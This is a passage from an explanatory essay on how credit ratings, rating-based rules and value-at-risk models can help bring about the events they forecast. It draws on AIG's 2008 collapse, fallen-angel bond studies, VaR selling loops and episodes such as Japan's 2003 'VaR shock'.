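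The value of the insured securities was most open to dispute because they rarely traded, so each side relied on models to price them. From the summer of 2007 AIG argued that a lack of buyers had temporarily depressed prices, and it negotiated with the banks over how much collateral to post. What was being priced could also vary. In a letter to the US market regulator, AIG (2009) distinguished between a security's market value and the cost of replacing the swap on it. A downgrade left much less to dispute, since anyone could look up AIG's rating.

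The rating agencies also had a choice. In July they told AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that they would wait for his new strategy, due on 25 September, before reviewing the ratings, but at the end of August they decided not to wait. On the day of the downgrade, Willumstad and a Treasury official telephoned the agencies to ask for a delay, and the agencies refused. They could have known what a downgrade would set off, because AIG had published its estimate a month earlier.

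*Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce 2014) reports that executives at AIG's parent company had not known that the swaps required more collateral as the insured securities lost value. They had therefore set aside no cash for collateral calls.

### Whether the downgrade brought AIG down

On 12 September AIG told officials at the New York Fed that it had $8 billion in cash, which would last two weeks if its ratings held. A downgrade might force it to pay out $18.6 billion within a week. By this estimate, the downgrade brought the crisis forward by a week or more, and AIG might have used the extra time to sell businesses or find a lender. But AIG made the estimate before Lehman's bankruptcy, and two weeks was probably too optimistic.

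AIG had been losing cash all summer. Its *Form 10-K* for 2008 shows that the parent company had $17.6 billion at the start of July and raised another $3.25 billion in August. Another AIG filing reports that falling prices and downgrades of the insured CDOs forced it to post $5.9 billion of extra collateral during July and August. AIG's own rating did not change in those months. By 12 September, two of its subsidiaries could no longer replace all their short-term debt as it fell due.

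AIG's life insurers were facing a run at the same time. They lent bonds to banks, usually for a month, in return for cash, which AIG invested until the banks wanted it back. Firms that lend securities normally keep such cash in assets they can sell quickly, but at the end of 2007 AIG had 65% of it in securities sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults.

When banks returned the bonds and asked for their money back, AIG could not sell these investments at acceptable prices. Banks demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September, and AIG paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. The banks did not need a rating clause to demand repayment, because they could decline to renew the loans.

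Peirce argues that this run was as important to AIG's collapse as the swaps, and that official accounts have neglected it. She quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who attributed AIG's difficulties mainly to collateral calls on its derivatives. New York's insurance regulator agreed that there was a run, but said that the swap subsidiary's troubles had caused it and that the insurers could otherwise have wound down their lending gradually.

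The two causes are hard to separate, because news of each problem made AIG's other trading partners more nervous. McDonald and Paulson think the fear of lower ratings also made banks quicker to withdraw from the lending programme. If so, some of the damage from the ratings came through people's decisions, as it had when investors stopped buying PG&E's commercial paper.

McDonald and Paulson estimate that the two businesses had also lost a total of about $50 billion by 16 September, compared with shareholders' equity of $96 billion at the end of 2007. These losses would have occurred even without the rating clauses.

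Balson and Rausser (2016), in *Pretrade and risk-based clearing*, calculated how much collateral AIG would have had to post if a risk model had set the amounts from the price movements of mortgage securities. The calls would have started earlier and been larger at first, but by August 2008 the total would have been similar. Balson and Rausser think the early calls would have pushed AIG to reduce its risk in time. On this view, the thresholds did harm mainly by hiding the problem while AIG could still have fixed it.

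### Short of cash or insolvent?

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* (2011), Federal Reserve policymakers heard that AIG had a liquidity crisis but that its solvency was unclear. If AIG was solvent, a downgrade that triggered immediate demands for cash could have destroyed a sound company. If its debts exceeded its assets, it would probably have failed later anyway.

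Accounts also conflict on why the attempt to arrange a private loan for AIG on 15 September failed. One bank told the Congressional Oversight Panel that AIG did not have enough good assets to secure the loan. New York Fed officials thought the banks had backed out to protect themselves after Lehman's failure.

The securities' later performance gives some support to both sides. In late 2008 a company set up by the New York Fed bought most of the CDOs that AIG had insured, for about 47% of face value. It collected interest and repayments, sold the CDOs mainly in 2012 and made a total return of 35%. AIG was therefore partly right that prices in the crisis were too low, although that return may also have been fair compensation for the risk.

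Cassano's claim that the swaps could not lose a dollar was wrong. By October 2014, 59% of these CDOs had suffered write-downs, which came to 12% of their original face value. McDonald and Paulson calculate that eight of AIG's 11 largest life insurers would have had negative regulatory capital at the end of 2008 without the rescue money. They conclude that AIG had both liquidity and solvency problems. That seems right to me as a reading of the balance sheets, but it leaves open whether AIG could have survived with more time.

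### The new ratings and the rescue

The new ratings, A- and A2, were well inside investment grade, even though AIG was about two days from running out of cash. Without a rescue, they would have been far too high as forecasts. The old ratings would have been even less accurate if AIG had run out of money two weeks later. AIG avoided default only because the New York Fed lent to it.

AIG used the loan to meet the collateral calls, but the clauses that required them stayed in its contracts. By the end of September, it had drawn $61 billion. Less than two months after the rescue, the rating agencies warned that they might downgrade AIG again because the loan had left it with too much debt. That warning helped persuade the Treasury to put public money into AIG also.

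The government then ended the swaps. The company that bought the CDOs paid AIG's trading partners $26.8 billion, and they kept the $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already posted. In return, they cancelled swaps on $62.1 billion of securities, so a downgrade of AIG could no longer trigger collateral calls on those swaps.

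## Ratings written into regulation, fund mandates and bond indices

A downgrade can also hurt a company with no rating clauses in its own contracts, because it affects the investors who own the company's bonds. Regulations, fund mandates and bond index rules all sort bonds by rating. A bond that drops below investment grade, which traders call a fallen angel, becomes costly or forbidden for many of its owners to hold.

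The company received its cash when it issued the bonds, so sales by those owners hurt it only if they push the price down. A lower price means a higher yield (the annual return a buyer earns at the current price), and the company will have to offer close to that yield the next time it borrows.

It is hard to tell how much of the usual fall in a bond's price on a downgrade to junk is due to the label itself. Agencies mostly downgrade companies that are in trouble, and buyers would pay less for those companies' bonds anyway. Ratings can also carry real information. Manso cites a study by Kliger and Sarig, which found that yields moved in the direction of the new ratings after Moody's introduced finer rating steps in 1982. The label's effect can be isolated when the rules that use a rating change but the rating doesn't, as happened in the US in 2003 and again in 2005.

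### What the rules require

The main rule for US insurers is a capital charge. An insurer must hold a minimum amount of capital that rises with the riskiness of its assets, so junk bonds increase the minimum. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009) reports that supervisors can step in when an insurer's capital falls below twice the minimum. The median life insurer in the paper's data had more than eight times the minimum. For an insurer like that, a downgrade raises the capital it must hold but hardly forces a sale.

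Insurers also face a limit on junk bonds. Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014) put it at 20% of assets in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*. But each US state regulates its own insurers, and Ambrose, Cai and Helwege (2010) note in *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* that many states ignore such limits for a bond that was investment grade when the insurer bought it. Banks and securities dealers have also had rating-based capital rules.

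Fund mandates, which set out what a manager may buy with a client's money, can be stricter than regulation. The European Central Bank (2020) notes in a box in its *Financial Stability Review* that a mandate can force a fund to sell a bond that is downgraded to junk. Chen and colleagues add that managers have reasons to be more cautious than regulation requires, because they have to justify a doubtful bond to an investment committee, to clients and possibly in court.

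Index rules leave the least room for judgment. Lehman Brothers ran the most widely followed US corporate bond indices, and it used a formula based on the agencies' ratings to determine whether each bond was investment grade. It estimated that investors measured the performance of $6.1 trillion against its indices in December 2006. A fund that copies the investment-grade index has to sell any bond removed from it, while an active manager can usually wait.

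### One bond on its way to junk

Suppose all three agencies rate a $400 million bond BBB- or the equivalent. S&P cuts it to BB+ in March, Moody's follows in May and Fitch in September. The date on which the bond becomes junk depends on whose rule applies:

| Rule | Rating that counts | Bond becomes junk in |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman index, old formula | Lower of Moody's and S&P | March |
| Lehman index, formula from July 2005 | Middle of the three | May |
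| Insurers' capital charge (from 2000) | Middle of the three | May |
| A mandate that bars only bonds all three rate as junk | Highest of the three | September |

The deadlines for selling also differ. An index fund has to sell around the time the bond leaves the index, typically at the end of a month. A mandate may allow a grace period. The capital charge sets no deadline, so an insurer can keep the bond as long as it is willing to hold the extra capital.

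Buyers are harder to find than usual because the natural buyers of a corporate bond are other insurers, which face the same rules. Ellul and colleagues found that insurers held on average 34% of an investment-grade bond but only 8% of a junk bond. If insurers' share of the $400 million bond fell from 34% to 8%, other investors would have to buy about $104 million of it. Funds that copy Lehman's junk index would buy some, since that index admitted bonds of $150 million or more. Momin finds in *Rising from the Ashes* that dealers build up large inventories right after such downgrades, then gradually sell the bonds to new investors as prices recover.

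The selling is slower than the term "forced sale" suggests. In the data of Ellul and colleagues, insurers became net sellers about 20 weeks before the downgrade. Their net sales peaked in the week of the downgrade, averaging $1.3 million per bond. That was almost three times the figure for bonds cut only as far as BBB-, but small next to $104 million.

### Changing the label and nothing else

In February 2003 the SEC certified the ratings of a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) of Canada, for use in investment regulations. DBRS had already been publishing ratings, so certification gave investors no new information about any company, but it changed the regulatory status of some bonds. For example, under one SEC rule for securities dealers, a bond counted as investment grade only if at least two certified agencies rated it so. A bond rated BBB- by S&P, BB+ by Moody's and BBB-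 by DBRS would have failed that test before certification and passed it afterwards.

In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission certified the rating agency DBRS, allowing its ratings to be used in bond investment regulations. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then moved towards the level implied by the DBRS rating. Where DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's cost of debt fell by 39 basis points.

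Kisgen and Strahan found that certification affected yields mainly when the DBRS rating was better than the bond's other ratings. If certification had worked by making investors trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have pushed yields up about as much as its high ratings pushed them down. The finding fits regulation better, because an extra good rating can help a bond qualify, while an extra bad one often changes nothing.

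The second experiment came from a change to an index rule, not a regulation. On 24 January 2005 Lehman announced that from 1 July its bond indices would use the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch instead of the lower of Moody's and S&P. Many bonds were "split-rated", meaning the agencies disagreed, and Fitch often gave the highest rating. Chen and colleagues studied 57 bonds that the new formula moved from junk to investment grade. No agency had changed its rating of these bonds, and their status under official regulations, which mostly used the middle rating already, stayed the same.

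By the time of the announcement, the yields of these bonds had fallen by 0.21 percentage points more than those of comparable bonds. By 1 July the difference was 0.64 points, about equal to the full yield gap between BBB- and BB+ bonds. For a bond with the group's average maturity of nearly 13 years and coupon of about 7%, trading near face value, those falls correspond to price rises of roughly 2% and 5%. Daily trading in the bonds temporarily doubled, and the buyers included insurers and investment-grade mutual funds.

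The smaller figure is safer to use because all 57 bonds changed status on the same day, so anything else that happened to junk bonds in those months could distort the comparison. Agencies were downgrading General Motors (GM) and Ford at the time, and junk bonds as a whole performed worse than investment-grade ones. Chen and colleagues controlled for market movements and excluded GM and Ford bonds, but they also found that part of the relabelled bonds' premium varied with the gap between the two indices.

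Index funds can't explain the whole gain. Of the 57 bonds, 23 came from issues too small for the investment-grade index, which required at least $250 million, so no index fund had to buy them. Their prices rose too, and their gains were not statistically different from those of the other 34, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Active managers seem to have used Lehman's formula as their own definition of investment grade.

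Investors also paid more for bonds that both Moody's and S&P rated BB+ and Fitch rated higher. These bonds were still junk under the new formula, but a single upgrade from either Moody's or S&P would now make them investment grade.

Lehman's reasons for the change show how much an automatic rule can depend on the people who maintain it. GM was one of the largest borrowers in the index, and under the old formula a downgrade to junk by S&P alone would have removed it and set off very large sales. Lehman normally consulted three advisory councils that met once a year, but this time it convened them by telephone at short notice, while S&P was reviewing GM's rating and word of the plan was reaching the press. Under the new formula, GM would stay in the index after an S&P downgrade as long as Moody's and Fitch kept it at investment grade. S&P cut GM to junk that May, three months after Lehman changed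 the formula but before the change took effect in July.

### Do forced sales push prices too low?

These experiments show that the label itself affects a bond's price. Some also claim that owners sell fallen angels so quickly that prices drop well below what the bonds are worth. Researchers can't observe what a bond is worth, so they look for a rebound. A price that falls because too many owners are selling at once should recover when they have finished, while one that falls because of bad news should stay down.

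Ellul and colleagues followed 1,179 US bonds that agencies downgraded to junk between 2001 and 2005. They adjusted returns for trading costs and for movements in interest rates, credit spreads and share prices. The median bond was already down about 10% two weeks before the downgrade and stayed near that level until four weeks after it. By week 20 the loss had shrunk to about two percentage points. Bonds that agencies cut only to BBB- lost less than 4% and did not recover.

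Losses also depended on who owned the bonds. In the five weeks after the downgrade, the median loss was over 14% for bonds held by weakly capitalised insurers and under 8% for those held by strong ones. The weak insurers were also more likely to sell. In the 2011 version of the paper, Ellul and colleagues add that the effects appear larger when the insurance industry is in distress and other potential buyers are short of capital.

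Ambrose and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that insurers sell fallen angels heavily, at almost four times the monthly rate for a typical low-grade bond. They looked at the issuers' shares to separate the effect of this selling from the effect of the news. Insurance rules restrict junk bonds much more than shares, so if the share price doesn't react to a downgrade, the downgrade was probably not news.

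The bonds lost 11.7% relative to the market when the shares fell, and 1.3% when the shares did not react. The 1.3% loss, based on only 67 companies, was not statistically different from zero. When Ambrose and colleagues counted only Moody's and S&P ratings, the loss was 2.4% and statistically significant. Both the 1.3% and 2.4% losses are close in size to the 2% gain around Lehman's announcement, so a small label effect is compatible with both studies.

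I think the two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different periods. Ambrose and colleagues compared a trade from the two weeks before the downgrade with one from the two weeks after. In Ellul and colleagues' data, the median price barely moved over those four weeks, because the fall had come earlier. Ellul and colleagues also dated the downgrade from the first agency to act, while Ambrose and colleagues waited for the last, so they may have missed a fall that sellers had already caused.

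The early fall is also a problem for the fire-sale account, because it came before any rule had taken effect. Insurers could have been selling before the rules applied, but Ambrose and colleagues found that when a downgrade conveyed no new information, insurers sold more in the month after it than in the month before. They read this as a deliberate strategy. Waiting for the downgrade makes it clear that the insurer is selling because of a regulation, so a dealer has less reason to fear hidden bad news and can offer a better price.

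Some of the rebound may reflect a change in which bonds were trading, because the median fallen angel traded only 27 times over the whole period and each week's figure covers only the bonds that traded that week. Ambrose and colleagues attribute the rebounds mainly to information. In *Correlated Trading by Life Insurers and Its Impact on Bond Prices*, Chiang and Niehaus found no rebound after life insurers sold the same bonds at the same time, which suggests that the insurers were reacting to news.

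European evidence also suggests that much of the price movement happens early. The ECB found that prices typically adjust over an extended period before a downgrade to junk. Bolognesi, Ferro and Zuccheri (2014), in *The Impact of Fallen Angels on Investment Grade Corporate Bonds Portfolios*, found significant abnormal returns on euro bonds before and around the first agency's downgrade. But Khan (2015), in a digest of that study, reports that prices also moved predictably after bonds left investment-grade indices. Removal from an index follows mechanically from ratings that are already public, so that later movement is hard to attribute to news about the company.

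### What reaches the company

A change in the price of old bonds affects the forecast event only if it changes what the company pays or does. *The Real Effects of Securities Indices* examines this using another change of formula, made by the investment bank Merrill Lynch. From the end of 2004, Merrill averaged three agencies' ratings instead of two. Companies whose bonds dropped out of its investment-grade index as a result later invested less and paid higher yields when they next issued bonds. The cut in investment was larger for companies that relied more on outside money. Chen and colleagues counted 17 bonds that fell below investment grade, so few companies can have been affected.

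It is less clear whether this makes default more likely. Higher yields weaken a company, but the companies that left Merrill's index also borrowed less and raised more money by selling shares, which reduces the debt they could default on. The extra cost is also modest. For a company that pays 7% on its debt, the 39 basis points in the DBRS experiment would raise the interest bill by less than 6%, and only as the company replaced maturing debt. Manso's example with more than one accurate rating assumed a rise of 73%. A label effect of this size could push a company already close to failing into default, but it is unlikely to make a junk rating self-fulfilling for a healthy one.

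## Risk forecasts that force banks and funds to sell

Rating agencies change their forecasts by committee, and months can pass between downgrades, but a bank's risk model forecasts every day how much the bank could lose on its holdings. When the forecast loss exceeds a limit, the bank has to sell. A large enough sale causes the kind of price fall that the model was meant to forecast.

### Value-at-risk

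The standard forecast of this kind is value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, define it for a bank whose assets are worth A₀ today and an uncertain amount A next period. At a confidence level c, VaR is the smallest non-negative number V for which

Prob(A < A₀ − V) ≤ 1 − c

With c at 99% and a period of one day, the bank should lose more than V on at most one day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, this reduces to the formula in Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002):

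VaR = W × 2.33 × σ

W is the value of the position, σ is the forecast volatility (the standard deviation of the daily return) and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst 1% of days in a normal distribution. Real returns have more extreme days than that. When Jorion ran a model of this type on US share prices from 1980 to 2001, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.74% of days.

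Hattori (2023) recounts in *VaRショックについて*, a Japanese case study of a bond-market crash, that JPMorgan developed VaR because its chairman disliked the long risk reports he received each day and wanted one simple figure. Banks can also easily set a limit on a single figure. When a trading desk exceeds its limit, the bank's risk managers tell it to cut its risk. They could raise the limit instead, so the response is less automatic than an interest-rate change under a pricing grid.

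A desk can exceed its limit without having bought anything, because σ changes from day to day even if W doesn't.

### How one sale leads to another

Suppose a bank holds $1,000 million of an asset with a forecast volatility of 1% a day. Its VaR is $23.3 million, exactly its limit. Trouble elsewhere then raises the forecast to 1.5%. At that volatility the limit allows a position of only about $667 million, so the bank sells $333 million.

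If each $100 million sold cuts the price by 1%, the price falls by 3.3%. The model now has a new return to learn from. A common method, made popular by JPMorgan's RiskMetrics system, puts a weight of 0.94 on the old variance (the square of volatility) and 0.06 on the square of the latest return:

new variance = 0.94 × 1.5² + 0.06 × 3.33² = 2.78

The forecast volatility is now 1.67%, the square root of 2.78, and the limit allows a position of only about $600 million. The remaining position is worth $644 million after the price fall, so the bank has to sell another $45 million.

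The loop stops after the second sale, which moves the price by only 0.45%. That is much less than the forecast daily volatility of 1.67%, so the forecast starts to fall. Under this method, the forecast rises only when the latest return, up or down, is larger than the volatility already forecast, so a sale must move the price by more than that to keep the loop going.

Three banks with the same position, limit and model would together sell three times as much as one, which would change the result a great deal. A slower model would also change it a great deal. The table adds a slower version with weights of 0.992 and 0.008, the fastest model of this type that international bank regulation allowed when Jorion wrote.

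| Banks and weights | First price fall | New forecast volatility | Second sale, per bank | Total price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, 0.94 and 0.06 | 3.3% | 1.67% | $45 million | 3.8% |
| Three banks, 0.94 and 0.06 | 10% | 2.85% | $249 million | 17% |
| One bank, 0.992 and 0.008 | 3.3% | 1.52% | None | 3.3% |
| Three banks, 0.992 and 0.008 | 10% | 1.74% | $26 million | 10.7% |

Three banks using the fast model also make a small third sale, and each ends up with about $300 million of its original $1,000 million. Even this loop dies out, because the banks have less and less left to sell.

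The example leaves out two things that would prolong the selling. Buyers may withdraw during the crash, so that each $100 million sold lowers the price by more than 1%. Losses may also lower the limit. If the single bank sets its limit at a tenth of its capital, the first price fall costs it about $22 million of its $233 million in capital, and the second sale rises from $45 million to about $102 million.

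The slow model looks better in every row, but it reacts less to large price moves. A one-day move of 4.7% raises the fast model's forecast from 1% to 1.5%, while the same increase in the slow model's forecast takes a move of 12.5%. A bank using the slow model would therefore keep holding $1,000 million well after the danger had grown.

### Margin and volatility targets

Many traders face a similar limit set by somebody else. A trader who deals in futures or buys with borrowed money must post collateral, called margin, to protect the lender or the clearing house (a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades). Initial margin covers losses that might occur before anyone could close the position, so its size depends on a forecast, often a VaR. Variation margin only settles price moves that have already happened. A trader who can't pay one or the other loses the position.

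Initial margin limits the size of a position much as a VaR limit does. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2008) that margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987. A trader with $15 million who lost nothing in the crash could hold 3,000 contracts before the increase and only 1,000 after it.

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, speculators buy from customers who want to sell now and hold the asset until other customers want to buy. They borrow to do this from lenders who set margins to control their own VaR. If the price drops, the lenders may not know whether the cause was bad news or a shortage of buyers. Since bad news tends to bring more volatility, they raise the margin. Speculators then have to sell, the price falls further and the margin rises again. Losses on the speculators' existing holdings force more sales,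 and the two spirals reinforce each other.

But a lender who knows that the buyers are only late can safely lower the margin, because the price is temporarily below the asset's value and that gap is a cushion against further losses. So the same fall in price can lead to a higher or a lower margin, depending on what the lender knows about its cause. A formula that uses only past prices can't distinguish between the causes.

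When margins rise as prices fall, the model can have two equilibria, as a company's credit rating could. Trading is easy and margins are low in the first, while in the second margins are high and few traders can afford to buy. Each margin level is right for the market conditions it creates. If speculators have just enough capital to sustain the first equilibrium, a small loss can push the market into the second.

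A volatility-targeting fund writes the same response into its investment rule. It adjusts its holdings so that their forecast volatility stays at a target:

holdings = fund's capital × target volatility ÷ forecast volatility

A $1 billion fund with a volatility target of 10% a year holds $1 billion of shares when forecast volatility is 10% and $667 million when it is 15%. The fund adjusts to every change in the forecast, whereas a bank well below its VaR limit can ignore a rise in volatility. The fund also buys when the forecast falls, so it adds to demand in calm markets.

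### Accurate forecasts of volatility that the banks cause

In the example with three banks, the model forecast volatility of 1.5%, and a fall of 10% followed. A better model might allow for the sales its own forecast would set off. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, work out what such a forecast would look like. They use the term "endogenous risk" for the volatility that market participants' reactions add to the effect of news.

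The banks in the model are indifferent to risk and limit their holdings only because their VaR may not exceed their capital. Other investors buy more as prices fall. Actual volatility then comes from news and from the trades banks make when their capital or the volatility forecast changes. In equilibrium, the forecast must equal the volatility that results, so it is a fixed point, like the self-consistent default forecasts described earlier.

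There is only one such forecast for each level of the banks' capital K:

σ(K) = s × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x), where x = α²δ/K

In this formula, s is the volatility that news would cause by itself, α sets how strict the VaR limit is, δ is the size of the other investors, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral. In the paper's example s is 40% a year and α²δ is 12.5. Putting different amounts of capital into the formula gives:

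- With capital of 20, volatility is about 11%. Banks are strong enough to absorb shocks that would otherwise move the price.
- With capital of about 9, volatility is 40%, the same as if there were no banks.
- With capital of about 4, it is 59%. Banks now sell after bad news and make it worse.
- As capital approaches zero, volatility returns to 40%, because the banks have almost nothing left to sell.

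A model that forecasts 59% volatility when capital is 4 is accurate, but nearly a third of that volatility comes from banks obeying their limits. Checking the model's forecasts against later prices would not reveal the banks' contribution. The rule does not always do harm, since the same banks calm the market when they have plenty of capital.

The paper also considers two assets whose underlying values are unrelated. When banks run short of capital they sell both, so the prices start to move together. This would also raise the VaR of a bank that had counted on one asset to offset losses on the other.

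The size of these effects in practice is less clear. Danielsson and colleagues chose parameters to give roughly the volatility of a risky share and had not yet estimated them from data. A discussant of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand asked for a comparison with the size of the actual crisis. Earlier simulations in Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin's *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (2001) also produced deeper and longer price slumps when traders had VaR limits, but those results also came from a model.

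### US banks in 2008

Adrian and Shin checked whether eight large US banks, including Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and Citibank, kept their equity equal to their value at risk (VaR). If a bank follows this rule, and v is its VaR per dollar of assets A, then its equity E is vA and its leverage, A/E, is 1/v. When v doubles, the bank has to halve its assets or double its equity, and banks rarely raise much equity in a crisis.

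Average VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its usual standard deviation during the 2008 crisis. Average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the average ratio of VaR to equity hardly changed.

The individual banks followed the rule less closely. The rule predicts a slope of −1 when the logarithm of leverage is regressed on the logarithm of v. For the five investment banks in the group, Adrian and Shin estimated slopes between −0.38 and −0.48. With a slope of −0.4, a doubling of v goes with a fall in leverage of about 24%, instead of the 50% the rule predicts. In the crisis quarters alone, the slope across the banks' averages was close to −1.

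Even a slope of −1 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because VaR per dollar of assets and leverage both depend on total assets. If a bank cuts some almost riskless lending and its VaR and equity stay the same, VaR per dollar of assets rises and leverage falls by the same factor, even though no forecast forced the bank to cut lending.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that VaR forecasts forced the banks to sell. VaR models rely on past data, and VaR per dollar peaked only in June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by option prices. By then the banks had already done much of their selling. Changes in leverage were also more closely correlated with the price of insurance against the banks' own default (−0.52) than with changes in VaR per dollar (−0.33). Nervous lenders could have forced the banks to shrink before their risk models did. This is consistent with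 Adrian and Shin's theory, in which creditors limit a bank's leverage and the VaR rule results from the terms they set.

### Japanese government bonds in 2003

The 2003 sell-off in Japanese government bonds that gave Hattori's study its title is known in Japan as the "VaR shock". The ten-year yield rose from about 0.4% in June to 1.6% by September. A ten-year bond loses roughly 10% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point.

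*Overview*, Packer and Wooldridge's (2003) survey of that summer's markets for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how the sell-off began. An auction of 20-year bonds on 17 June attracted little demand, and banks and hedge funds sold. On 19 June the ten-year yield jumped by 0.16 percentage points to 0.69%. The higher volatility pushed investors who relied on VaR models over their limits, and prices fell further as they unwound their positions. On 4 July the yield reached 1.4% before closing at 1.05%.

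According to figures quoted in Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*, the standard deviation of daily yield changes rose from 0.02 points to more than 0.07 over the summer. A bank at its risk limit that measured bond risk by this number alone would have had to sell over 70% of its bonds. The selling ended, according to the same account, when yields became high enough to attract buyers who did not use VaR.

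Data on which banks sold only partly support the VaR explanation. Hattori shows that Japan's largest banks reduced their bond holdings in June, August and September, while regional banks hardly changed theirs. It is also uncertain whether the large banks' total VaR rose. Japanese banks owned a lot of shares, and share prices were climbing as bonds fell. Gains on shares offset losses on bonds, so a bank's VaR across all its assets may have fallen. In that case, VaR limits could explain the sales only if banks applied separate limits to their bond holdings.

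Investors had other reasons to sell. Many banks also had stop-loss rules, which require a sale after a certain loss whatever the forecast. Yields were rising in the US, and investors had begun to doubt that the Bank of Japan would keep supporting the market. *Price Developments of Japanese Government Bonds in 2003*, by central bank economists Nakayama, Baba and Kurihara (2004), concluded that the swings basically reflected a changing outlook for the Japanese economy and that banks' hedging was one of several additional influences. VaR limits probably made the June fall in bond prices steeper, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the rise in yields from 0.4% to 1.6%.

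### Volatility products, margin calls and tariffs

The clearest case of a mechanical response is the crash on 5 February 2018 of funds that bet against volatility. The VIX index is a forecast of the volatility of US shares over the next month, calculated from option prices, and futures contracts let investors bet on its future level. The funds, known as inverse volatility products, promised the opposite of the futures' daily return, so they had to adjust their positions every day.

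If a product has $1,000 million of assets and has sold $1,000 million of futures, it loses $100 million when the futures rise by 10%. It now has $900 million of assets but owes futures worth $1,100 million, so it must buy back $200 million of them. If the futures rise by 50% instead, it must buy back $1,000 million. Products that promised twice the futures' return also had to buy after a rise.

That day US shares fell by about 4% and the VIX rose from 17 to 37. Much of the rise in the futures came in the last minutes of trading, when the products had to buy them. One of the products, Credit Suisse's XIV, lost more than 90% of its value, and the bank wound it up. The purchases certainly pushed up the price of the futures, which serves as a forecast of share volatility, but it is harder to tell how much they added to the volatility itself.

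In *Contagious Margin Calls*, Foley, Kwan and colleagues (2021) found that a sudden increase in margin requirements in March 2020 was correlated with the withdrawal of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares around the world. The pattern was concentrated in shares that depended most on high-frequency market makers, whose business needs little besides margin. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at over 300% and stated that it had caused the withdrawal. The later version reports only a correlation, which is the safer reading because the pandemic also gave these firms good reasons to withdraw.

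Margin calls jumped again in April 2025, after the US announced larger tariffs than markets had expected. Their total value rose by 180% between 2 and 10 April, and disputes between trading partners rose by 25%, according to OSTTRA figures reported by Laura Matthews of Reuters. OSTTRA processes derivatives trades after they are agreed. Its data cover more than 90% of the market for privately negotiated derivatives, according to Hedgeweek's *Tariff driven volatility triggers surge in derivatives margin calls*.

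Much of the increase, however, was variation margin, which traders pay to cover losses from price moves that have already occurred. They would have owed that money even if no model's forecast had changed. The calls could still force sales, but those sales are evidence of the effects of losses and cash shortages rather than of a forecast.

The episode was also short. After the US suspended the tariffs for 90 days, margin calls fell back to their earlier level. BIS's *Understanding the swift market recovery after the April 2025 tariff shock* (2025) attributes the rebound in share prices through mid-May mainly to the retreat on tariffs. The VIX, which had more than doubled, dropped below its starting point. The change of policy was enough to stop any self-reinforcing forced selling that had begun.

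### Did the banks all hold the same things?

Jorion thinks critics have blamed VaR for crises it did not cause. He disputes the claim that VaR limits worsened the market turmoil of 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The claim depends on VaR users starting with similar positions. If one bank has bought an asset and another has bet against it, higher volatility obliges the first to sell and the second to buy, so they can trade with each other without moving the price.

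Banks keep their positions secret, so Jorion studied their trading revenues. The daily trading revenues of six large US banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. Jorion's *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007) gives 0.17 for the same banks and period, and he notes that the correlations double when measured over five days.

The 2007 paper also followed 11 US banks from 1998 to 2003, using the capital that regulators required them to hold against trading losses. This capital charge depends on each bank's VaR. Across the 55 pairs of banks, quarterly changes in the charge had an average correlation of −0.033, and only one pair had a correlation significantly different from zero. In the third quarter of 1998, in the middle of the turmoil, the total charge for all 11 banks rose by just 4.5%.

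Those numbers can't settle the question, because VaR is the product of position and volatility. If volatility rises by half and every bank sells a third of its holdings, every bank's VaR stays the same. Adrian and Shin would expect a flat charge from banks that were selling heavily to stay within their limits. Jorion concedes in passing that perhaps volatility went up and banks cut their positions.

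The low correlation of revenues is better evidence, but it is an average over more than two years of mostly ordinary days. The six banks lost more than their VaR on only a few days, most of them between August and October 1998, the period under dispute.

Jorion's argument about the regulatory charge is stronger. International rules set the charge at yesterday's VaR or at least three times the average VaR of the last 60 trading days, whichever is greater. The multiple of the average is nearly always higher. With the fast weights from the earlier example, yesterday's VaR would exceed it only after a price move of 12 standard deviations, and Jorion found only one such move in his share and currency data, on 19 October 1987. The rules also required banks to use models that react slowly. For a fixed holding of US shares, the charge reached its 1998 peak at the end of November, after the crisis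 was over. Most banks also had far more capital than the rules required, so a higher charge would not have forced them to sell.

This means the capital charge was not to blame for the events of 1998, but it is much weaker evidence about other VaR limits. Hedge funds and investment banks did not have to follow the capital rules and could use models that reacted faster. Lenders and clearing houses set margins by their own methods.

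Traders who start out behaving differently can still end up selling together. Danielsson and colleagues compare the selling loop to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened. Pedestrians had been walking at their own pace, but once the bridge moved, they all adjusted their stance together and pushed it further. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) gives August 2007 as an example from finance, using a strategy that bought some shares and bet against others so as to be unaffected by the market as a whole. Many of the funds using this strategy held the same combinations of shares and lost money together when they tried to get out, although they had looked safely different from ordinary investors.

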